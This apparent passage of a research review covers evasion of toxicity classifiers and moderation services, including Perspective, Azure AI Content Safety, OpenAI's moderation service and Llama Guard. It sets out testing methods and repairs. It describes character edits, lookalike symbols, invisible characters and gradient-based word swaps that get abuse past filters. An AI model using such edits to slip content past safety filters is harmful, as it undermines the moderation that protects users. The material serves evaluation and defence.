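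The same update changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks that relied on Perspective to measure toxicity. A developer who compared a new model's score with older published scores could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model.

### What Perspective's closure does to published findings

Jigsaw plans to keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026 and won't help customers move to another service. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026, so only researchers who already have access can repeat old tests before the shutdown.

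The closure affects a large body of work. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 evaluated it as a system for detecting abuse. Another 140 used it as a measuring tool to study online discussions (50 papers), filter training data for language models (29) or evaluate language models (61). The remaining 18 were critiques.

After the closure, nobody will be able to test the particular flips that papers have reported. The result that "Idiiot" scored 0.20 in February 2017 is still valid, but nobody will be able to check whether a different edit would have worked on the same model, or whether a flip reported in 2019 was typical of that version.

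Papers that used Perspective to measure toxicity have a harder problem. If a researcher finds less toxicity on a forum in 2022 than in 2018 and scored each comment when it was posted, the drop may be due to a new model rather than politer users. Rescoring both sets on the same day would distinguish between these explanations, but only while the service is running. Perspective's biases also affect the results. For example, developers who used it to filter training data risked removing harmless text about the groups whose names raised its scores.

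The team released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some of the evidence. The archive includes an identifier for each text but not the text itself, so researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets. They can use the scores as a fixed baseline for new classifiers. The archive is less useful for studying small wording changes, because it has no scores for rewordings that weren't already in the datasets.

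Audits of other commercial services could also become impossible to repeat. OpenAI can change its moderation model while keeping the same name, ending in "latest", and it has already withdrawn the version used in HateBench. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recommend open models with clearly numbered versions, since a researcher can save a copy and run the same test years later. Detoxify partly meets that need, but its developers trained it on data Jigsaw released, so it may share some of Perspective's errors.

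## Testing platforms and their case reports

Sites that use Perspective will need another toxicity classifier by the end of 2026, and the provider of the new one may later replace its model. Few sites can hire a research team to audit every version. Testing platforms automate much of that work. Universities and research labs offer some for free, and security companies sell others.

### The steps of a test

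A tester first collects seed texts, which are comments with known labels, preferably from the site that will use the classifier. The seeds should include both harmless and toxic comments so that the test can find flips in both directions. The tester then runs the classifier on the seeds and sets aside any that it already misclassifies. Without this step, existing errors inflate the count of flips, as they did for Llama Guard in TaeBench.

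Next, the tester generates variants of each seed by writing them by hand, filling in templates, asking a language model for paraphrases, or running a search program that chooses edits based on the scores. A search usually finds far more flips than a fixed list, so a report has to state which method the tester used.

The tester then sends each seed and its variant to the classifier at about the same time and records both scores, the threshold and the model's version. If the classifier is a language model whose verdicts vary from run to run, one query per text is not enough. Suppose a model calls a comment toxic in 80% of runs with either wording. Single runs of the two versions will produce different verdicts 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the edit has no effect. Taking the majority verdict of nine runs for each version cuts this to about 4%.

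A changed verdict is an error only if the edit didn't change the text's correct label. Software can discard some bad edits, but people have to judge the rest, ideally without knowing which edits changed the verdict.

The tester then sorts the confirmed flips by likely cause. Twelve flips produced by misspelling the same insult may all come from one gap in the training data, while three flips that each involve a different identity term may point to a wider problem.

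After the developer changes the classifier, the tester reruns the old pairs to see whether the fix worked. The tester also runs new pairs of the same kind to see whether the model has learned more than the old examples, and ordinary harmless comments to see whether it now flags too much.

### TextAttack

TextAttack is an open-source Python program that runs automated searches. It builds each search from four interchangeable parts (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which Bespalov and colleagues later used to describe ToxicTrap. The examples in *TextAttack* concern sentiment, but the parts work the same way for toxicity. The settings below would test the sentence "It's stupid and wrong" for under-flagging.

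| Part | Setting in this example |
|---|---|
| Goal function | Toxicity score falls below 0.5 |
| Transformation | Swap two neighbouring letters |
| Constraints | Alter one word at most, and none shorter than four letters |
| Search method | Greedy, starting with the word that affects the score most |

These settings allow only nine variants, five of "stupid" and four of "wrong", so the program could try them all. A long comment with synonyms for every word would need a search method that tests only some of the variants.

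To test for over-flagging, the tester starts with a harmless sentence and changes only the goal function, so that the search succeeds when the score reaches 0.5. To find out whether synonyms do more damage than typos, they change only the transformation, so any difference in the results comes from that change. Separately published attacks can rarely be compared this way, because each research team tends to use its own code, texts and target model.

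The 2020 version of TextAttack included 16 published attacks as ready-made recipes. It could test any model that takes text and returns scores, so a site could connect its own classifier. Morris and colleagues tested a small sentiment classifier that was right on 77.3% of unaltered sentences. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under the HotFlip recipe, 23.5% under DeepWordBug and 2.2% under TextFooler. A company could truthfully call this classifier fairly robust or almost useless, depending on which recipe it ran.

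The recipes also have different constraints, so the low figure doesn't prove that TextFooler is the best search. On the *TextAttack* page of PyPI, the main index of Python software, the maintainers advise against comparing recipes directly for this reason. They also report that two leading synonym attacks often failed to preserve meaning, and that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints until the edits satisfied human readers, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Much of the models' apparent weakness in those tests therefore came from edits that didn't meet this standard.

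TextAttack stores the model's output for each text and reuses it if the search returns to that text, which made one genetic search five times faster. If the toxicity scorer is a language model whose verdicts vary, the stored output would hide that variation, so a tester would need to retest successful pairs separately. According to GitHub's *Releases*, an early version of TextAttack reported fewer queries per attack than it had made, so query counts from different versions may not be comparable.

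The program is still in use but changes slowly. Version 0.3.10 was out by May 2024, and the next version, 0.3.11, came out in August 2026. The maintainers still describe the program as "alpha".

### CheckList

With CheckList, the tester lists what the model should be able to do, such as handle negation or ignore typos, and writes many simple cases for each ability, rather than searching for the most damaging edit. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrows this idea from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs without looking at its code. The tool supports three kinds of test.

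A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. For toxicity, a tester could use the template "You are ⟨negation⟩ ⟨insult⟩", with "not" or "never" in the first slot and "an idiot", "a fool" or "a liar" in the second. The template produces six harmless sentences, and the failure rate is the share that the classifier flags as toxic. The 2017 version of Perspective would have failed on "you're not an idiot" at a threshold of 0.5.

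In an invariance test, the tester edits a text in a way that shouldn't change whether it is toxic, and expects the same verdict. For example, "You're an idiot" and "You're an idiiot" should get the same verdict. Because this holds whatever the right verdict is, a site can run the test on thousands of its own comments without paying anyone to label them first. However, a failure doesn't show which of the two verdicts is wrong.

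A directional test checks whether the score moves the right way after an edit. If the tester adds "You're a fool" to the end of a comment, its toxicity score should not fall. CheckList can allow a small tolerance, such as 0.1. A drop from 0.70 to 0.55 would fail this test, but a count of flips would miss it if the threshold were 0.5, because both scores are above that.

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test sentiment analysis in three commercial services and two fine-tuned language models. The table shows some of the failure rates from November 2019.

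| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo added (invariance) | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Place name changed (invariance) | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Negative phrase added (directional) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Complaint negated at the end (minimum functionality) | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

An example of the last type is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should not count as negative. Four of the five systems got most such sentences wrong. Random typos caused few failures, so a tester who tried only those would have thought all five systems fairly stable. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either, since BERT scored 92.7% on one.

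The researchers wrote the negated complaints themselves, but made the other three tests by altering real tweets about airlines. The four rates don't show how often the services misjudged unaltered tweets, and they don't directly measure errors in detecting toxicity. HateCheck applies the same approach to hate speech, and its English tests save a site much of the work of writing its own.

Ribeiro and colleagues also report that a team responsible for a commercial sentiment model had already tested it extensively but found new faults using CheckList. In another study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many faults. These results come from the tool's own developers, but a list of abilities would plausibly help people think of tests.

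CheckList seems to get less maintenance than TextAttack. Its GitHub page has the code but no formal releases, and an April 2025 record on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, dates the last change to January 2024. TextAttack includes a recipe based on CheckList's invariance tests, so a website that wants only those tests could use TextAttack instead. Neither tool provides human reviewers to judge whether an edit preserved the label.

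### What the companies sell

Commercial platforms offer staff and support as well as software, but their main business is testing chatbots and other language model applications. Mindgard, a British company, began as a spinout from Lancaster University in 2022. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026), the venture capital firm Album VC led its latest funding round in August 2026. IT Brief UK lists three uses for Mindgard's platform: finding "shadow AI" (usually AI tools that employees use without approval), attacking a customer's AI systems to find weaknesses (red teaming), and protecting those systems while they run.

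Haize Labs has a similar focus. Its *How does automated red teaming work?* describes running search algorithms against a language model to find inputs that cause particular kinds of behaviour. Other companies in this market include Giskard, Gray Swan and Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco.

When a platform tests a chatbot, it may use a toxicity classifier to identify abusive replies, so the classifier's mistakes end up in the report. Suppose the platform sends 1,000 harmless questions to a chatbot, and 10 of the replies are abusive. If the classifier catches 80% of abusive replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the platform will report about 28 abusive replies, but only 8 of them will actually be abusive. This kind of test doesn't test the classifier itself, so a customer who wants that has to ask for it specifically.

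Ownership also matters, because some testers now belong to companies whose products customers might want to test. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a platform for finding and fixing weaknesses in AI systems, and planned to build Promptfoo's technology into one of its own products. This gives OpenAI's customers a convenient way to test their applications. But Promptfoo would no longer be an independent tester if it compared OpenAI's moderation service with a competitor's.

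### Mindgard's report on Azure

The most detailed case report from a commercial tester concerns Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that developers use to filter messages to and from a chatbot. Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes the company's tests of the service's text moderation in early 2024. The service gives a text a severity score in each of four categories. Mindgard set the threshold at 4 and counted an edit as successful if it lowered the score below that.

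The test set contained 1,000 posts from a white supremacist forum, 109 labelled "hate speech" and 891 labelled benign. Mindgard tried five kinds of character edit, such as adding accents or spaces, and seven published methods that find the most important words and change those first. The character edits reduced what the company calls detection accuracy by 83.05% to 100%, and the word-based methods reduced it by up to 58.49%.

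Before any editing, the service was right on 90% of the posts. This sounds good, but a filter that passed every post would have been right on 89.1%. The two figures also imply how many mistakes the filter made. If it caught H hateful posts and wrongly flagged F benign ones, then

H + (891 − F) ≈ 900, so H − F ≈ 9

The service therefore flagged only about nine more hateful posts than benign ones. If it flagged 60 of the 109 hateful posts, for instance, it also flagged about 51 benign ones. Some of those benign posts may have been reasonable to flag, since a post on such a forum can be offensive without meeting the dataset's definition of hate speech. Still, the filter performed poorly on these posts before anyone altered them.

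The losses after editing can't refer to all 1,000 posts, because hiding every hateful post from the filter would have lowered overall accuracy by at most 10.9 percentage points. They probably refer to the hateful posts or the ones that the filter originally caught, since Mindgard's shorter record, *Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety Guardrail Evasion* (2024), refers to lower accuracy on "a dataset of hate speech inputs".

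Mindgard doesn't give the counts, but the percentages, reported to two decimal places, narrow them down. No whole number of posts out of 109 gives either 83.05% or 58.49%. The smallest counts that fit are 49 out of 59 and 31 out of 53. If those are the true counts, the 58.49% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. It is unclear why the two totals would differ if every method started from the same posts.

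The highest result from seven methods also tends to be inflated by luck. If all seven had a true success rate of 45% on 53 posts, and chance affected each independently, the best would still score about 54% on average. Mindgard's "up to 58.49%" is accurate, but it describes the most successful method rather than a typical one.

The character edits are more convincing, because the losses were large and readers could probably still understand most of the posts. An invisible character, for example, changes nothing a person can see. The word-based results need more caution, because Mindgard reports no check by human raters, and in HateBench a quarter or more of such edits could change a text's meaning or target. Mindgard also gives no starting scores, so some posts may have been just at the threshold. It did not test whether the same edits made the service flag harmless posts.

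Mindgard reported the problem to Microsoft on 4 March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged it three days later. By June, Microsoft had rated the issue "moderate" and was working on fixes. By October, it had introduced stronger protections. This response suggests that the weakness was real, but it doesn't confirm how large it was. Mindgard gives no results from after the changes, so its percentages describe only the service in early 2024.

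Hackread and AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, both published Mindgard's findings, but neither repeated the test, so their reports don't independently confirm the results. Hackread's *Azure AI Vulnerabilities Allowed Bypass of Moderation Safeguards* is a news article about research that Mindgard had shared with the outlet. The AVID (2026) entry repeats Mindgard's own summary and credits the company. The 2024 audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues isn't a replication either, because it tested Azure Content Moderator, a different Microsoft service, with other texts.

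### Haize Labs and OpenAI's moderation service

In January 2024, Haize Labs published *Content Moderation APIs are Really, Really Bad*, a post about OpenAI's free moderation service for developers. OpenAI introduced a new model for the service that September. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes it as more accurate, especially in languages other than English. Any weaknesses the service had in January 2024 may therefore no longer apply, and new ones may have appeared.

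OpenAI's June 2026 document for developers gives the newer model's performance in each category and describes a measure against bias towards certain groups, but it reports no test of small wording changes. The HateBench replication is a better guide, because Becker and colleagues attacked the newer model directly.

### Why case reports are hard to weigh

A company that sells tests has an interest in finding failures. It chooses which service to test, which edits to try and which results to publish, and a report that a competitor's filter held up well would attract few customers. Mindgard also now sells run-time protection, so it may gain if customers lose confidence in cloud services' built-in filters. These interests don't make its findings false, but a set of published case reports will make moderation services look worse than a random sample of tests would.

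Feffer, Sinha and colleagues note in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that red teaming is central to policy discussions and company messaging, but the term's meaning is still unclear. A customer who reads that a classifier "failed red teaming" can't tell whether the tester ran an automated search with thousands of queries or asked a few people to type insults.

Replication would help most, but it is rare. An outsider needs the seed texts, the edits, the threshold and access to the same version of the model, which the provider may have replaced before the report comes out. Responsible disclosure makes that replacement more likely, because the tester gives the provider time to fix the weakness before publishing. This protects users by shortening the time in which others can exploit it, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the result. Testers could reduce this problem by releasing their harmless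 seed texts and the scores of every pair, including the pairs that didn't flip.

### A worked report

An invented example shows how a sound report would reach its main figure. A tester takes 500 comments that a classifier judges correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and makes one edit, chosen in advance, to each. The classifier changes its verdict on 40 of the 500 pairs. Three raters then read these 40 pairs, mixed with pairs that didn't flip, without knowing which pairs flipped. By majority vote, they find that 30 of the 40 edits left the correct label unchanged.

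The raw flip rate is 40 / 500 = 8%, but 10 of those flips may have been correct responses to a change in meaning. The confirmed rate is

p = 30 / 500 = 6%

A different sample of comments would have given a somewhat different rate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.06 and n = 500, the interval runs from about 4.2% to 8.4%.

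This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester had used 100 comments with five edits each, and all 30 confirmed flips came from 12 of the comments, the rate per pair would still be 6%, but the label flip rate would be 12%. A seller could choose to publish either figure. The interval would also be wider if some comments are easy to flip whatever the edit, because five edits to the same comment would then provide less information than edits to five different comments. If the 12 comments were split evenly between those that flipped once, twice, three times and four times, the 500 pairs would provide as much information as about 170 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 3% to 11%.

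The raters' verdicts on the unflipped pairs also affect the flip rate. If the raters find that a tenth of the 460 edits in those pairs changed the correct label, only 414 are valid tests. Adding the 30 confirmed flips gives 444 valid pairs and a flip rate of 6.8%. The correction is small here, but it would be large if the tester's program produced many bad paraphrases.

The report should also give separate rates for under-flagging and over-flagging. Suppose 300 of the original comments were toxic and 200 harmless, and the edits flipped 24 of the toxic comments to harmless (8%) and 6 of the harmless ones to toxic (3%). On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the same edits would flip the verdict on about 3.3% of all comments (0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 3%), roughly half the 6% overall rate in the test.

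Now suppose the developer retrains the classifier, and only 6 of the 30 confirmed flips remain. The fix worked on most of the known examples, but the developer may have used them for training. On 500 new comments with the same kinds of edit, the tester finds 20 confirmed flips, or 4%. Chance could explain the drop from 6%, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 4.7 percentage points to a rise of 0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 4%, the tester would need about 1,900 independent pairs in each round.

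## Attempts to repair the instability

A repair can prevent flips and also test an explanation for them. If misspellings lower toxicity scores because they break up familiar words, correcting the spelling should raise the scores again. But a repaired classifier can also do better on a test just because it flags more text overall, or less, so the repair's side effects matter as much as the improvement.

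### Cleaning the text first

The simplest repair is to correct the text before scoring it, without changing the classifier. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tried this on Perspective in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*. They took 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website and made 1,000 altered versions of each at two levels of damage. Their program replaced letters in the insulting words with lookalike symbols, inserted spaces or punctuation, and repeated letters. The average score was below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lower level of damage and for 22 at the higher level.

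The researchers then added a filter that looks for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms and replaces them with the plain spelling. The filter brought the average score back to within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments at the lower level and 20 at the higher level. The largest remaining shortfall was 0.26. The filter roughly doubled the processing time.

The result supports the idea that the altered spelling alone caused the low scores. But the test was easy for the filter, because the list held 23 terms taken from the same 24 comments and the filter was designed for the kinds of edit the researchers used. The researchers also didn't run the filter on harmless comments, so the test can't show how often it would turn an innocent word into an insult. Real misspellings are harder to correct, and the spelling correctors that Ye and colleagues tested left many of them unrepaired.

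A second filter deleted negated insults. "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 86% for toxicity, but 25% with "NOT idiots" removed. The filter improves the score, but Perspective itself still doesn't handle "not" correctly. The filter also only catches phrases on its list, so it would probably miss "not really idiots".

### Encoders that read characters

A developer can instead build a classifier that handles altered words itself. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) trained a model on a large body of web text and comments. They altered 70% of the words and had the model predict the originals from the altered words' characters and the surrounding text. Context matters because "duck" may be a bird or a disguised swear word. They then fed the model's internal representation of each word into a toxicity classifier.

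To test it, they scrambled letters in toxic words, replaced letters with lookalikes, or swapped the words for similarly spelled ones. They also tried distractors, harmless phrases copied from the comment and added at the end. The table shows the share of toxic Wikipedia comments that each classifier caught. The last column is for classifiers also trained on altered comments.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Altered words | Distractors | Both | Both, after training on both |
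|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4% | 60.8% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 76.5% |
| Character encoder | 89.4% | 64.2% | 81.0% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Average of the two | – | – | – | 72.5% | 79.9% |

BERT lost 31 percentage points on altered words, and the character encoder lost 25. The encoder reads characters and was trained on these same edits, so it should have lost much less if broken tokens were the whole problem. This agrees with the finding by Tao and colleagues that tokenisation explains only part of the effect. The test doesn't rule out a larger benefit from a better encoder, though, because this one was small and some edits turned an insult into another real word, which left no misspelling to repair.

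The character encoder was also worse than BERT at handling distractors, and it had no advantage when the researchers combined the two kinds of edit. Averaging the two models' scores raised the share of toxic comments caught to 72.5% but did not raise the F1 score. The published figures imply that only about 50% of the comments the combined model flagged were toxic, compared with 59% for BERT alone, so it caught more mostly by flagging more comments. After training on altered text, the combined model had a small advantage, with an F1 score of 62.8 against BERT's 61.4.

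### Adversarial training

That training on altered text is a form of adversarial training, the most common repair. The developer runs an attack on the classifier, gives each edited text the correct label, adds these texts to the training data and retrains. Some versions repeat the process, attacking the new model each time. In its strictest form, the aim is to choose the weights θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x′, y), for x′ in A(x)

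Here y is the correct label of text x, L is the loss, and A(x) is the set of edited versions that the attack can produce. The model trains on the version of each text that gives the highest loss, so it cannot reach a low loss by classifying only the easy versions correctly.

The weakness is that A(x) contains only the edits the developer thought of. Swapping two letters of "idiot" produces different fragments from replacing a letter with a digit, so a model that learns that one set of fragments signals an insult learns little about the other. Kurita and colleagues point out that even the same kind of swap produces different fragments in different words, so the model may not find a pattern to learn.

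In their own results, BERT recovered only about half of the loss, rising from 60.4% to 76.5%, even though it was trained on edits from the same program and list of toxic words that the test used. On unaltered comments, its F1 score fell from 68.5 to 65.3. The share of toxic comments it caught barely changed, so the drop came mainly from extra false alarms. Many attacks on comments also still succeeded after ToxicTrap's retraining.

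Training a classifier on one kind of edit helps much less with other kinds. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate BERT classifier on each of nine kinds of edit. Each did well on the kind it was trained on but worse on nearly all the others, and on many it did no better than guessing.

### Switching off attention heads

Adversarial training changes a classifier without identifying which part of it was at fault. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the faulty parts directly. They studied attention heads, the components that let a language model use some words in a text to interpret others. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each, separately on Jigsaw's comments and on the machine-written statements in ToxiGen.

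They then attacked the four classifiers with a white-box method that uses gradients to shift the numbers representing each word and picks the nearest real words. In one example, changing "observations" to "terms" in "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" made a classifier miss the insult. In another, changing "USA" to "us" made a classifier flag a harmless complaint about the immigration system. The attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of the texts, depending on the classifier. The researchers don't report having human readers check that the labels stayed the same.

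To find the vulnerable heads, the researchers set each head's output to zero in turn and reran the classifier on the successful attacks. Accuracy started near zero because they had kept only texts that fooled the model. On Jigsaw, switching off a single head raised accuracy by 70.4 percentage points for RoBERTa and 50.5 points for BERT. On ToxiGen, switching off the best single head raised it by only about 24 points for either model. When they chose the heads using half of the attacks and tested them on the other half, the results differed by less than one point.

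They also compared this repair with two kinds of adversarial training. "Gradient training" takes the numbers that represent the words and, during training, shifts them in the most damaging direction. "Edited texts" adds successful attacks to the training data. The table gives accuracy on the attacks, with the change in accuracy on unaltered text in brackets.

| Classifier | Two heads switched off | Gradient training | Edited texts |
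|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% (−0.2) | 42.7% (+0.1) | 65.8% (−6.1) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% (−0.6) | 69.0% (+0.4) | 59.1% (−10.9) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% (−1.0) | 35.0% (+0.8) | 45.3% (+0.5) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% (−0.7) | 38.7% (+0.7) | 58.9% (+0.2) |

Switching off heads worked best on Jigsaw and worst on ToxiGen. The gradient training figures for Jigsaw come from that method's best round, so they make it look more effective than it was. One round later, BERT's figure had fallen from 42.7% to 10.9% and RoBERTa's from 69.0% to 12.4%.

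Furniturewala and Zubiaga explain the reversal by noting that, on Jigsaw, one attention head does much of the classifying and the attack exploits it. Switching off that head in RoBERTa lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 11.6 points on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. On ToxiGen, switching off any single head lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. This fits the shortcut explanation, because Jigsaw's comments often contain obvious insults that one head could detect, while ToxiGen's hate is mostly implicit.

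But the mix of texts also helps explain the large gains on Jigsaw. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments the researchers attacked were toxic, so most of the successful attacks were harmless comments that the classifier now flagged. A classifier that labelled every comment harmless would have correctly classified at least 88% of the attacks on BERT and at least 76% of those on RoBERTa, beating every repair in the table. It would also have been right on 92.1% of the unaltered comments.

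A further experiment makes it possible to separate the two kinds of error. The researchers varied the share of toxic texts, r, from 10% to 90% and measured the gain from switching off two heads each time. If the repair has a fixed effect on each kind of text, then

gain = r × (gain on toxic texts) + (1 − r) × (gain on harmless texts)

The published gains lie almost exactly on such lines. Extending the lines to 0% and 100% toxic gives the estimates below.

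| Classifier | Disguised toxic texts caught again | Wrongly flagged harmless texts cleared | Extra unaltered toxic texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0% | 74% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0% | 97% | 41% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 14% | 34% | 2% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 40% | 26% | none |

On Jigsaw, the repair therefore caught essentially none of the toxic comments that the attack had hidden. It made the classifiers less likely to label any comment toxic, so RoBERTa missed about 41 more of every 100 unaltered toxic comments. The reported loss of "at most 0.6 points" looks small only because fewer than 8% of the comments in that test were toxic. When 90% were toxic, the measured loss was 36.9 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that these heads mainly detect toxicity. The repair to RoBERTa on ToxiGen was more useful, despite its less impressive result, because it reduced both kinds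 of error with little loss.

The researchers extended the method to Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 1,024 heads. Switching off one head raised accuracy on 1,000 successful ToxiGen attacks from 3.3% to 40.6%. This gain is hard to interpret because random guessing would get half of these attacks right, and the researchers did not measure how this repair affected accuracy on unaltered text. There is some indirect evidence that it did little harm there, since the head was not among the ten that mattered most for unaltered text. In this model, none of those ten heads was among the ten most vulnerable to attack.

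The gains also varied by the group mentioned in the text. With two heads switched off, the Jigsaw version of BERT recovered 49.7 points on texts about Black people and 57.5 on texts about white people. On ToxiGen, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for texts about Chinese people to over 40 for those about Native Americans. Some Jigsaw groups had higher gains, up to 100 points for people with intellectual disabilities, but these figures are rough because they come from fewer than 30 examples. The ToxiGen figures are also rough, since about 700 attacks covered 13 groups.

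These figures measure how well the repair worked for each group, not how easily the attack fooled the classifier. On Jigsaw, they also depend on the mix of toxic and non-toxic texts. If a larger share of the successful attacks about one group were toxic, the repair would recover less for that group even if the heads treated every group alike.

The researchers tested the repairs only on texts designed to fool the original classifiers. An attacker with access to a repaired model could search again for edits that exploit its remaining heads.

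### Edits that arrive over time

People who want to get insults past a filter can also change tactics after each repair. A developer could retrain the classifier whenever a new kind of edit appears, but it may then become worse at handling the old ones. Kang and colleagues simulated this by introducing nine kinds of edit to Jigsaw comments, one after another. They first tested existing classifiers on all nine. The table gives the accuracy of three of these classifiers and of ContiGuard, the team's own system.

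| Edit | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | Detoxify | ContiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted | 77.2% | 66.2% | 61.6% | 85.6% |
| Letters repeated | 64.6% | 52.2% | 63.8% | 87.2% |
| Letters swapped | 70.5% | 61.1% | 61.9% | 85.2% |
| Letters removed | 60.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 84.0% |
| Lookalike characters | 64.8% | 50.8% | 57.0% | 90.4% |
| Letters replaced by asterisks | 63.3% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 82.9% |
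| Abbreviations and slang | 50.9% | 51.0% | 56.0% | 80.6% |
| Authoritative text added | 66.4% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 92.2% |
| Distracting words added | 64.4% | 81.1% | 75.7% | 90.2% |
| Average | 64.7% | 62.5% | 62.8% | 86.5% |

The reported declines imply that the three existing classifiers had scored about 84% to 89% on unaltered text. OpenAI's service performed well on text with added words but little better than chance on text with lookalike characters. Perspective and OpenAI's service failed almost completely on abbreviations, and ordinary spelling correction would not help because abbreviations leave no misspelled insult to correct.

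ContiGuard had trained on all nine kinds of edit and these classifiers had not, so its lead over them is weak evidence for its design. Comparisons with other BERT classifiers trained on the same edits are more informative. One that trained on each kind in turn, with no protection against forgetting, ended with an average accuracy of 78.3%. Another that trained on all nine kinds together reached 85.9%. ContiGuard trained on them in turn and reached 86.5%, so it largely avoided the loss of accuracy from forgetting.

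In ContiGuard, a language model notes what the altered text probably means and any signs of toxicity, and the classifier uses these notes along with the text. Training strengthens the features that best separate toxic from harmless texts. The system also keeps a few old examples and penalises the new version of the classifier for representing them differently from the old version. Removing the language model's notes lowered accuracy to 82.0%, while removing the stored examples lowered it only to 84.7%. The notes are therefore the most valuable part. They are a sophisticated form of text cleaning, which again suggests that much of the damage comes from words the classifier can't recognise.

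The team also tested the system on NoisyHate, the collection of misspellings written by real people. The system beat the best result in the original NoisyHate paper, 67.2%, but it did better after training on 20% to 60% of the artificial edits than after training on all of them. Kang and colleagues suggest that the artificial edits are more extreme than real ones, so training on too many of them can make a classifier worse at handling ordinary misspellings.

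The simulation does not include how attackers would respond to the classifier. The nine kinds of edit were fixed in advance, and ContiGuard had trained on each of them before the final test. The result therefore shows that a classifier can learn to handle new kinds of edit while still handling earlier ones, but not that it can handle kinds it has not been trained on.

### Averaging over rewordings

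A defence that doesn't depend on the kind of edit would avoid this problem. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, rely on the fact that every successful disguise keeps the original meaning. They use a language model to reword the incoming text several times, then score every version and average the scores. If only the disguised wording fools the classifier, the other versions should bring the average closer to the correct score. Training guard models to score paraphrases alike has the same goal, but changes the model rather than its input.

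They also prove that more rewordings help under certain assumptions. Let the scores have mean μ and variance σ², and let δ be the distance between μ and the threshold. With N rewordings plus the original text,

P(correct verdict) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

If the standard deviation σ is 0.25, δ is 0.2 and N is 9, the verdict will be correct at least 84% of the time. But the formula holds only if the ten scores are uncorrelated. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.3, because the classifier tends to score the same idea wrongly however someone words it, the guaranteed minimum falls to 42%. The mean must also lie on the correct side of the threshold, because otherwise averaging makes the wrong verdict more likely.

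The main experiments used rumours on Twitter, not toxic comments. The highest success rate among four attacks was 75.0% against an ordinary BERT classifier. Adversarial training lowered this to 63.4%, and averaging over rewordings lowered it to 31.9%. But asking a language model to clean the text once lowered it to 34.5%, so most of the benefit didn't require averaging. Combining the rewordings with five different classifiers lowered the rate to 19.7%.

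The full system, ARHOCD, also learns how much weight to give each classifier and each rewording, and adds adversarial training. The researchers trained it on three attacks, then tested it on those and a fourth. The known attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time and the new one 13.2%, compared with 13.6% and 16.8% without adversarial training. The training therefore helped about as much against the new attack as against the known ones, unlike in the ContiGuard tests. This is likely because the fourth attack, like the three training attacks combined, changes text at several levels, so its edits were not of an entirely new kind.

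It is less clear how well this would work for toxicity. The study's hate speech collection had only 100 test comments, too few to detect differences of a few percentage points. Language models also tend to soften abuse when they reword it, which could lower the average score of a toxic comment and let it pass.

### Proofs that no listed edit works

The repairs above all rely on tests, which cover only the edits someone tried. Certified robustness is instead a proof that no substitution from a fixed list will flip a given text's toxicity score. For a short comment, a program can prove this by scoring every permitted version. Longer comments have too many versions to score one by one, so the proof has to cover them all at once.

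This is easy for a classifier that adds up word weights, like the invented one that scored "you idiot" at 0.88. Suppose the list allows "you" to become "u", worth +0.1, and "idiot" to become "moron", worth +3.3, or "fool", worth +2.9. The lowest possible logit uses the smallest weight for each word:

−2.0 + 0.1 + 2.9 = 1.0, which gives a score of 0.73.

No combination can score lower, so the comment is certified at a threshold of 0.5. If the list also included "idiiot", which adds only 0.3, the lowest score would be 0.17 and the proof would fail. In a real language model, each word changes the effect of the others, so a program must calculate a cautious range of values at every layer. These ranges can become so wide that the proof fails even when no flip exists.

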